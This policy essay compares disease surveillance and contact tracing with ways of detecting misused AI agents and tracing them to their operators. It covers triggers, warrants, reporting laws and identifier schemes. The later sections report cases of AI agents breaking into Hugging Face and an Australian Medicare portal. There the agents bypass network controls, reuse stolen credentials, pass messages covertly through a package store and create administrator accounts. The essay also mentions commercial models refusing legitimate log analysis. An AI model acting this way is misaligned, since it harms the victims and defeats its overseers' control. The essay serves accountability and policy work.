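A diagnosis of a notifiable disease usually justifies identifying a patient, and for measles a single suspected case is enough. The reporting deadline depends on the danger. States phone CDC within four hours about a case of smallpox and within 24 hours about measles, and they report most other diseases in the next routine transmission. These notifications leave out the patient's name, which stays with the state and local staff who have to reach the patient.

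HIPAA, the federal privacy law, allows these reports but doesn't require them, so a hospital could lawfully choose not to report a disease if its state has no reporting rule for it. HIPAA sets separate conditions for police requests.

Knowing someone's name doesn't give officials the power to make them do anything. Most people answer contact tracers voluntarily. In July 2020 Rockland County, New York, subpoenaed eight people who had refused to talk to tracers after a party, threatening them with fines of $2,000 a day. Confinement requires more evidence. In October 2014 the state of Maine asked a judge to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, to her home. She had no symptoms, and the judge found that the state had not shown confinement to be necessary, but he ordered her to accept daily monitoring.

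Some states also have laws about the pooled tier. Since 2016, West Virginia has required every emergency room and urgent care centre to send de-identified data daily, under the same rule that governs reportable diseases, or face administrative or criminal penalties (West Virginia Bureau for Public Health, *Syndromic Surveillance Program*). Hawaii has relied on hospitals to take part voluntarily. Lewin (2026), who runs the state's health planning agency, supported a bill that would let the health department require these data from hospital emergency departments and publish only aggregated figures. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, testified that more than 90% of Hawaii's emergency departments already took part, largely because of federal payment incentives, but that any hospital could stop at any time. Like Hawaii's hospitals, AI providers that publish usage statistics choose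 what to release and can stop releasing it.

### When pooled data lead to people

Chickenpox became reportable in Florida in 2006, but doctors reported few cases, even after health officials mailed guidelines to every practitioner. *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance* (O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) describes how staff at the Miami–Dade County Health Department looked for unreported cases by searching chief complaints in ESSENCE for "varicella" or "chicken pox". From March to December 2008 they also searched daily for severe or urgent conditions such as anthrax and meningitis, for clusters of vomiting, diarrhoea or food poisoning, and for other reportable conditions such as measles and mercury poisoning.

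When a search found a match, staff contacted the hospital's infection control practitioner, the employee responsible for stopping infections from spreading inside the hospital. The practitioner could look up the patient and confirm or rule out the disease. The health department investigated further only if the practitioner confirmed it.

The searches flagged 1,813 of 740,320 emergency visits, about six a day. Staff judged 1,052 of these (58%) relevant. The rest included patients with a chicken bone in the throat, flagged as chickenpox, and patients with malabsorption, flagged as malaria. O'Connell and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,052 turned out to have the disease they were flagged for, so 58% is only the share of matches worth asking about. That is still far better than the statistical alarms in New York, Austria and Ontario, which found no new outbreaks apart from expected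 seasonal illness.

On the night of 31 August 2008, five patients arrived at one hospital in a little over two hours. One had "meningococcemia", a bloodstream infection that can kill within hours, as the chief complaint, and the other four had been exposed to it. Five visits were too few to set off an alarm, and the hospital had not phoned. Because the search found them, health department staff were able to give preventive treatment to 36 close contacts. (O'Connell and colleagues describe the patients as women, but their own table gives ages from 3 to 11.)

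These searches ran on first-tier data, but the name of a dangerous disease in one patient's record triggered the phone calls, not a high count. That trigger worked more like a late notifiable-disease report. When staff looked for clusters, they often needed to identify only a place. They traced outbreaks of stomach illness to a homeless shelter, an assisted living facility and a restaurant, and gave each one advice on controlling infection.

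In August 2020, soon after students had moved in, University of Arizona researchers found the coronavirus in pooled sewage from one dormitory. The university responded by testing all 311 residents individually, and it isolated two infected students who had no symptoms. That autumn, the researchers compared sewage from 13 dormitories with students' test results. When the sewage was positive, testing found a case about 82% of the time.

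That figure is much higher than the 1% in the worked example of an AI provider, mainly because infection was common. During the pandemic, a building with several hundred students had a good chance of housing an infected person even before anyone tested the sewage. The university also had a list of residents, a quick test that cleared almost everyone, and a way to help those who tested positive. Wisconsin officials traced an unusual coronavirus lineage to one company's toilets, but they had no evidence of danger to the public and asked for volunteers.

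### Five triggers in one invented case

A provider has no equivalent of a throat swab that can clear 309 people in an afternoon. The closest it can come is to read what the agents did, which exposes the work of every account holder it checks. Its choice of trigger therefore determines how many innocent people's work it reads.

Suppose a criminal operator uses agents on four accounts with one provider to look for weak logins at hospitals. On day 1 the agents add 40 scanning sessions to a daily count that averages 100 and triggers an alarm at 130. On day 3 one agent gets into a hospital and copies patient records. On day 5 a different hospital complains to the provider about repeated login attempts. On day 12 the first hospital discovers the theft, and its logs match one of the provider's sessions. On day 14 the operator threatens to wipe that hospital's medication records that night unless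 it pays.

We use the rates from the earlier example, with 500 series and, every 100 days, 68 false alarms and one operation like this. Decoy servers record a rise in 60% of real surges and on 5% of ordinary days. We assume that each ordinary session belongs to a different, innocent account holder, such as a security firm testing a client's network, and that the provider looks up everyone behind the flagged sessions when a count sets off the trigger. We also assume that 10 complaints every 100 days can be matched to an account and that 6 of them are mistaken.

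| Trigger | Earliest identification | Chance of catching the operation | Innocent people identified per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count crosses 130 | Day 2 | 80% | About 8,900 |
| Count crosses 130 and decoys also record a rise | Day 2 | 48% | About 490 |
| Victim's complaint | Day 5 | Depends on a target noticing | 6 |
| Confirmed severe event | Day 12 | Depends on the victim finding the damage | Close to none |
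| Emergency | Day 14, within hours | Only if lives are in danger | Few, but staff can't check first |

Only the two triggers based on counts could let the provider identify the operator before the break-in. With the simple threshold, the provider would identify about 11,000 innocent people for each operation it caught. Requiring a second signal would cut that to about 1,000, but the provider would then miss more than half of such operations.

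A victim's complaint includes details such as the time of each login attempt and the internet address it came from. One of the six mistaken complaints might be about a security firm that the hospital's own IT department had hired. Provider staff could check each complaint before passing on a name, as Miami's infection control practitioners did. Staff could compare the complaint with the session records and ask the hospital whether it had ordered a security test. A few hours of this work could remove most of the errors.

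A confirmed severe event is the closest match to a diagnosis. It is also the slowest trigger, because the provider has to wait for the victim to discover the damage. Doctors report suspected measles to health departments before a laboratory confirms it, because the disease can spread in the meantime. The same reasoning would justify acting on a credible complaint when an agent is still attacking other hospitals.

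An emergency trigger lets staff identify the operator at once and justify doing so afterwards. It needs a strict definition, because otherwise staff could call almost any break-in at a hospital urgent and bypass the other triggers. Danger to life is a workable test. The threat to medication records on day 14 meets it, and the theft on day 3 probably doesn't.

The provider can avoid many of the false identifications in the first two rows by treating reading a session, suspending an account, and finding out who owns it as separate steps, which the table combines. Suppose staff see the 140 sessions from day 1 labeled with random numbers instead of account names, and find that 40 of them run the same unusual code. They can suspend the four accounts behind those sessions without learning who owns them. On a false alarm, they would usually find no such link and would have no reason to go further.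 Staff would still be reading innocent people's sessions, so it is better to review only the roughly four alarms per 100 days that the decoys confirm than all 69.

Pooled alarms are therefore good grounds for examining unnamed sessions but not for looking up names. A complaint that staff have checked against the records, a confirmed severe event or a danger to life can justify looking up a name. Suspending an account without identifying its operator leaves the operator free to open new ones.

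### Who may look up the name

A provider can examine its own account records without anyone's permission. Customers accept terms of use that allow it to investigate abuse, and staff who use Clio's safety mode can already trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts in it. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts the government but not private companies.

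A state has to use legal process. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets US investigators subpoena a customer's name, address and payment details from certain communications companies, but generally requires a warrant for the contents of stored messages. A company may volunteer records to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Congress wrote the Act for email and computer storage, and it is unclear how far it covers the records of AI agents. If it applies, the provider could give the police its session records on day 14 of the invented case without a warrant. On day 12, with patient records stolen but nobody in physical danger, it would normally have to wait for a warrant.

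No law lists kinds of agent misuse that must be reported with a person's name, as state laws do for diseases. The closest equivalents are new laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
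- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

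| Law | Events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds listed above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

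These laws differ from disease reporting in what a report contains. A measles report names a patient, whereas a report under SB 53 gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, so it need not name any operator. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised yearly summary, which would pool the data from the reports.

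The thresholds are also far higher than those for disease. In the invented case, California's law would not require a report on day 12, because the theft of one hospital's patient records falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. European regulators might treat it as a serious incident if the theft violated patients' fundamental rights. For an event of that size, the provider's own policy largely determines whether anyone outside the company learns the operator's name.

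### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

A shooting in Canada drew public attention to how providers use this discretion. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI had identified and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

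O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. An automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referral at the time.

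This case concerned a person chatting and not an agent at work, but any provider would follow the same sequence of detection, human review and escalation. The detection system and the first human judgement worked, but the escalation trigger required more certainty than the conversations provided. OpenAI's criteria now recognise that violence may be imminent even if a user does not mention its target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

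O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government, review the thresholds its automated systems use, and improve its detection of banned users who come back.

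The last promise addressed OpenAI's failure to find the attacker's second ChatGPT account until after the police had released her name, even though it had a system meant to catch banned users who return. Users can evade a ban that isn't tied to a person by opening another account, and in this case a name supplied from outside allowed OpenAI to connect the two accounts.

OpenAI's published wording has changed less than its practice. Its earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, says that reviewers "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that self-harm cases are not referred, to protect privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* describes an additional stage, in which staff investigate a limited number of serious cases in more depth and assess the risk with structured criteria. OpenAI then notifies the police when conversations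 indicate "an imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Both versions use the word "imminent", but the standard of evidence for establishing it has loosened.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported the first figure for the new approach and pointed out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day, and at most roughly one per million users, since OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. For readers to judge whether the criteria are too loose or still too strict, OpenAI would have to publish how many referrals it made under the old criteria, how many the police found worth pursuing, and how many attackers had accounts that it reviewed and did not refer. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter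 limits for teens asking about firearms*.

OpenAI set these criteria itself and could change them without a vote or a hearing. Florida's doctors, by contrast, had to report chickenpox because the state had added it to a public list. The criteria also cover only physical harm to people, so in the invented hospital case they would not lead to a referral until day 14.

### From nineteen phones to three names

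US police can use a geofence warrant to look for a suspect among everyone who was near a crime scene. The warrant orders a company to hand over data about every phone that was in the area at a certain time. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The U.S. Supreme Court described one such search in detail and ruled on it in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

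In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. Twenty-five days later they obtained a warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

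1. Google gave the police anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. There were 19.
2. The police picked nine, and Google provided their movements over two hours, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police picked three, and Google gave them the names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury then charged with the robbery.

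On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours and were held by a company. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, which has to examine each of the three steps. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the appeals court had scheduled a hearing. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling won't help Chatrie himself, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective.

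Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in a concurring opinion that the anonymised stages were not a strong safeguard. The warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, but it didn't require them to or give any criteria. They first asked for more data and account details on all 19 phones, and cut the list only because Google insisted. For three of the nine phones chosen at the second step, the data showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. In Jackson's view, the second and third steps violated the Fourth Amendment because no judge had approved the choice of whom to examine more closely.

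Removing names from data is therefore a weak protection if the same people decide, without written rules, whose names to restore. It would be weaker still inside an AI provider, where one company would both hold the data, as Google did, and request the names, as the police did. Google could push back because the request came from outside.

Chatrie also affects how a state could obtain a provider's records. In the abstract published in *New Draft Article* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Orin Kerr says lower courts could read the decision as a rule about location data, mobile phones, or private records held by companies in general. Only the last reading would clearly cover the logs of an AI agent running on a provider's servers. Some of the Court's reasoning supports that reading, since it compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their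 own even though Google stores them. An operator's instructions to an agent and the files the agent works on are at least as private as many emails. But the Court also relied on how revealing a person's movements are and how indispensable phones have become, and those reasons would not obviously apply to a company's fleet of software agents.

NC Criminal Law discusses warrants for the identities of people who searched Google for certain terms, which are a closer parallel than warrants for location data. A request for every account whose agents had tried to log in to a particular hospital's systems would also start from an act and look for the person. The police could skip the warrant in an emergency, because the Court left that exception in place for geofence searches.

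In the invented hospital case, a staged warrant could avoid the defects that Jackson identified. Suppose 12 of the provider's agent sessions connected to the hospital's systems on day 3, and the hospital's logs show that the intruder logged in at 02:14 and finished copying records at 02:50. The police would ask a judge for a warrant to obtain the times and actions of all 12 sessions, labeled with random numbers instead of account names. The warrant would state in advance that they could learn the account name only for sessions active during those 36 minutes. If one session qualified, the provider would name that account holder, and the other 11 would remain unknown.

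That warrant would not identify the operator's other three accounts. To identify them, the police would have to return to the judge with new evidence, for example that all four accounts ran the same unusual code. On day 12, a one-day wait for a warrant would matter little because the records had already been gone for more than a week. On day 14, with the hospital's medication records due to vanish that night, the police would use the emergency exception and explain themselves to a judge afterwards.

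## Tracing an agent to the people responsible

The warrant in the hospital case gives the police one account name. They still need to know who started the agent, whether other agents took part and which other organisations the agent reached. Health departments answer similar questions about an infectious patient through contact tracing.

### Why speed and cooperation matter

Contact tracing starts with an index case, the patient whose diagnosis opens the investigation. Before the interview, staff work out when the patient was infectious so they can ask about contacts during that time. Depending on the disease, they then offer each contact a test, a vaccine or advice to stay at home, and keep checking on the contacts until symptoms could no longer appear. A contact who falls ill becomes a new case, and staff trace that person's contacts too. They also trace backwards to find out who infected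 the index case.

In the Mesa County measles outbreak, investigators found one new case for every 45 contacts they followed. Tracing the outbreak back to its source was much slower, and Colorado did not learn of the likely source until October.

Delay also limits what staff can do for the contacts they find. A measles vaccine can still prevent illness if a contact gets it within about three days of exposure. The Mesa County agency heard of its first patient on 13 August, six days after the patient fell ill, so the vaccine came too late for anyone exposed before 10 August.

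Some people refuse to help, like the eight whom Rockland County subpoenaed. About a third of the employees in the Wisconsin building with the unusual coronavirus lineage never took a test.

These losses multiply:

share of contacts protected = share of patients interviewed × share of their contacts they name × share of named contacts reached in time

If each share is 80%, staff protect about 51% of all contacts. If a slow laboratory cuts the last share to 40%, they protect about 26%, and even perfect cooperation could not raise that above 40%.

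### From an action to a person

Tracing an AI agent means working back from one of its actions to the session where it happened, then to an account, an operator and a person. Each step is possible only if somebody kept a record before anything went wrong.

| Link | Record needed beforehand | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| Action to session | The target's log of times, addresses and logins; the provider's log of where each session's tool calls went | The agent works through someone else's computer; the provider doesn't record destinations |
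| Session to account | A separate key for each account, and ideally for each agent | Several agents share a key, or a thief uses it |
| Account to operator | Registration and payment details; a reseller's own customer records | The reseller keeps no records |
| Operator to person | A verified identity, or a company's log of who started each agent | False details; one company account that many staff use |

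Suppose the hospital's log shows a login at 02:14 from a particular internet address. The address may not identify the attacker, who could be using a rented server or a hacked computer. The agent's provider then has to search its own records. If it handles 10 million sessions a day and each lasts ten minutes, about 69,000 are under way at any moment, so the login time alone can't identify the session. A record of where each tool call went would narrow the list to the sessions that connected to the hospital, say, 12.

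A provider can't always keep that record. Some agents run their tools on the operator's own computer, so the provider sees only the model's written request to run a command. If the command starts a script that the operator wrote, the hospital's address may appear only in the script. Anthropic also has trouble telling which API requests belong to one session, so staff might find the request used to log in and miss the ones used to copy the records.

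The next link depends on API keys and OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a user on one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the shared systems that agents will need, treats them as a partial substitute for agent identifiers when tracing an incident, and warns that an internet address may not reliably identify a particular agent. A key identifies an agent only if no other agent uses it. In the research environment where OpenAI tested its models until July 2026, many agents shared one credential for the internal store of software packages, so a log of that credential could show that a research agent had connected, but not which one.

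A stolen key is worse than a shared one because it leads to the wrong person. If an agent logs in with a password that a hospital nurse once exposed online, the hospital's log will show the nurse's name.

When access to a model is resold, the provider can't identify an agent's operator from the account alone. A company may buy access, build a service on the model and sell that service to other companies, all through one busy account. Anthropic found resellers with accounts like this using Clio. To identify the operator, the provider needs the reseller to attach a customer number to every session and keep a record of the name that goes with each number.

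The last step in tracing an agent, from an account to a person, can fail even when everyone is honest. If 200 employees share one company account, the provider can name the company, but only the company's own records can show who started the agent.

With a downloaded model there is no provider, so investigators have to rely on traces of the software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls these traces partial identifiers because, unlike full identifiers, they are not unique to each agent. Agents from one release share the same model hash (a short code computed from the model's weights) and may share the same version tag. A model hash is more like the genetic type of a virus than the name of a patient. It can show that two incidents involve the same model, as sequencing linked the polioviruses in London to those in New York and Israel, but it can't show who ran the model.

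Partial identifiers can narrow a search when combined. Suppose a million agents are running, 5% of them use a given release, 1% have a particular set of tools and 0.1% were active in a given hour. If these traits are independent, fewer than one agent on average would have all three by chance. The version tag would not narrow the search further, because the release already determines it. Partial identifiers therefore need protection, as do the dates and ZIP codes in hospital messages.

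As in contact tracing, some cases are lost at each step of the chain. If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, tracing reaches a person in about 66% of cases, and at 80% in about 41%. If a reseller has kept no records, good records at the other links can't make up for it.

### From an agent to its contacts

An agent's contacts fall into four groups, and each needs its own record:

- copies of the agent, and agents that it started, which requires a record of which session started which
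- agents it exchanged messages with, which requires the messages or at least a log of senders and recipients
- passwords and keys it obtained or published, which requires a list that staff can compare with other organisations' lists
- systems it connected to, which requires the log of destinations

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) deals with copies more directly than other proposals. It proposes linking each agent's identifier to those of the agents that created it and the agents it created. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents through different providers. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. When victims complain, the police obtain a warrant for the providers' logs and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

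Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses through the companies that supply their connections, so identifiers might only save time. A user can also avoid the link by copying one session's text into a new session by hand. To catch that, a provider would have to compare the contents of the user's sessions, which Chan and colleagues consider appropriate only where the stakes are high.

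Agents don't forget whom they interacted with, but their records can be incomplete, and nobody can interview a session after it ends. The log therefore has to contain the information an interview would provide.

### Hugging Face: nine days to a name

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents in an internal test of how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

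Hugging Face discovered the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had worked out which credentials the agents had touched, but it did not know which model they ran on or whether a provider hosted it. It reported the attack to the police.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they searched files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI called Hugging Face to have the credentials changed. Hugging Face had already changed two of them during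 its response, and its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package store. OpenAI concluded from these matches that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July and, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, "filled in the part Hugging Face couldn't". The match came nine days after the first intrusion. It depended on both companies having lists of credentials to compare, and on OpenAI making a call about what it thought was a separate problem.

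OpenAI could have started tracing earlier, because its staff had found the equivalent of an index case but did not follow its contacts. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents in the same kind of test that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the compromised store offline and removed the shared credential from new research work, but the managers responsible for incidents did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another. Tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

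On 20 July, OpenAI responders disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

A search based only on messages would have missed one group of contacts. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, built on a different model, found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Tracers therefore also need to know who opened the files an agent left behind.

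The agents moved much faster than a measles outbreak. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. By the time OpenAI identified its agents, the break-in had been over for a week. Tracing helped with the clean-up and finding other victims, but Hugging Face's own defences had already ended the intrusion.

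Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack in more detail. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face recovered, while stopping the attack, from an outside computer the agents had taken over and used as a base. Commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

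The outside check of OpenAI's account was narrower. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June came before that period.

### Medicare: 83 days to an email

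In the second incident, it was the operator who found the victim. An OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a chronology based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. It puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

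| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices | Week of 13 July | Does not notice |
| OpenAI recognises its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in at most 54 days after it happened, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. A spokesperson said that time was for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

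The warning went to a mailbox where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia rated its impact "low", and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records.

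OpenAI knew which organisation to warn, but it lost time because it did not use a channel that somebody was watching at all hours, much as a contact tracer loses time with a wrong phone number. Providers and the organisations most likely to need warnings could exchange emergency contacts in advance, at almost no cost.

At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Doctors already follow that rule when they report suspected measles. Kwon also agreed that the break-in might have gone undetected without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would ask why government systems had missed it (Cyprus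 Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

OpenAI's review shows how expensive tracing is without an index case. Its models were reading about 50 petabytes of data, which took around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A searchable log of every outside system each agent contacted would quickly show which agents had contacted the Medicare portal. Staff would still have to read the sessions to learn whether an agent had used the portal normally or broken in.

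The list of affected systems grew during the search. At first, Australian ministers knew of three other government websites that the agent might have contacted, and said those contacts looked "entirely normal" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, including some that was not public, on at least five federal and state sites.

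In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents and a new regulator, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that ministers would consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

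If such an offence made the company responsible, investigators could stop tracing at the operator. No one at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in, so naming the employee who started the test would explain little. But when a criminal sends agents to attack a hospital, the police need to identify that person.

Both incidents were also easy cases for tracing. OpenAI was both provider and operator, had the agents' records, and had reasons to admit what it found. There was no reseller, no customer using a false name and no downloaded model. Even so, the two victims together could not name the operator until OpenAI came forward.

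### Giving agents identifiers

An identifier carried by the agent could let the victim start the trace from its own log. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. It would consist of a unique string and a set of attributes. The string would combine a code shared by all instances of the system with a code for the particular instance. The attributes could include the developer's description of the system, a list of past incidents, and links to parent and child agents.

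The agent would send this identifier with every request to another service. Suppose a user's shopping agent malfunctions and floods several discussion forums with messages. Each forum could block the agent's API token, but a token identifies a user or device on only one service, so the forums could not tell that the same agent was flooding them all. With a shared identifier, they could all report the same instance to the provider, which could then shut it down.

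The record is useful only if the identifier is genuine and belongs to the agent using it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks, in which someone alters an identifier on its way to the service, invents one and claims that a provider issued it, or attaches a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary encryption of web traffic protects against alteration, and a provider's digital signature protects against invention. Preventing the third attack requires binding the identifier cryptographically to the particular agent's output. Because these protections can fail, Chan and colleagues say that an identifier should probably not be the only evidence against anyone. If a criminal copied an innocent user's identifier, the user might be unable to show that the system was at fault.

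Operators would also need a reason to use identifiers. Services could limit how many requests an unidentified agent can make, and governments could require identifiers for large payments. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mostly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. An operator could also lend its identifier to someone else.

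Later work has added detail but hasn't settled whether the idea works. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let it stop one program without stopping the others. The paper warns that an attacker could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours identifiers that agents' owners generate cryptographically, so that no central company has to issue them. That would suit downloaded models, but an identifier that anyone can generate identifies a person only if a trusted body has checked who generated it. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

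The Medicare agent first visited the portal for ordinary statistics, so an identifier on those requests would have put OpenAI's name in the agency's logs. The agency might still have noticed nothing, since the identifier would not have raised an alarm, but once staff were looking, they could have found the operator in minutes.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably not have shown an identifier. They were using other people's credentials and had bypassed the controls on their internet access. The provider would have had to attach identifiers where traffic left its network, and the agents had found an exit that it did not control. A provider's own log of agent activity therefore matters more than anything the agent shows to others.

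### Sealing the link until a trigger is met

Identification can be built in without anyone seeing a name. A provider could do it in four steps:

1. When a session starts, the provider creates a random number and signs it.
2. The agent shows the number to each service it uses, and the service keeps it in its log.
3. The provider stores a locked table that matches each number to an account and, where there is a reseller, to the reseller's customer.
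4. When an escalation trigger is met, an authorised person opens one row of the table.

An agent's identifier, like a medical record number, would mean little to an outsider. Using a new one for every session would also stop services from tracking an operator across visits. Chan and colleagues compare the risk of permanent identifiers to that of cookies, which websites use to track visitors, and suggest that only government authorities should see a user's verified identity.

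Random numbers alone would make it hard to find an operator's other accounts. In the hospital case, the complaint on day 5 would lead to one of the four accounts. To find the rest, the provider could use a secret key to compute a code from each customer's verified company registration or payment details. The same details would always give the same code, and nobody could read the details from the code. Staff could then see that the four accounts shared a code and suspend them all before opening any row. An operator who registered with four different sets of details would have four codes, and staff would need other evidence, such as the unusual software that the agents ran.

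Providers must also keep the table long enough to trace an agent when an incident is discovered late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in and 83 to report it, and Services Australia confirmed the weakness on day 88. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days, nobody could have traced the agent. Keeping them for 90 days would have left only two days to spare, so a year is a safer minimum. When a customer's contract forbids the provider to keep its data, the provider could still ask to keep the session number, times and destinations, without the text.

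Opening a row also has to be quick. If permission took three days, agents that can take over several groups of servers in 13 hours would finish long before it was granted. The provider can suspend the session at once and open the row afterwards, and the emergency trigger covers cases where the name is needed urgently.

The records needed before any alarm are therefore fairly modest. Every session needs a number, an account, a log of destinations and a link to any session that started it, and every reseller must keep its own matching list. Checks on the operator's real identity could apply only to accounts whose agents log in to other people's systems, move money or contact strangers. Anthropic rated very few tool calls as irreversible, which suggests such work is a small part of the total, although the share of accounts that do some of it is probably larger.

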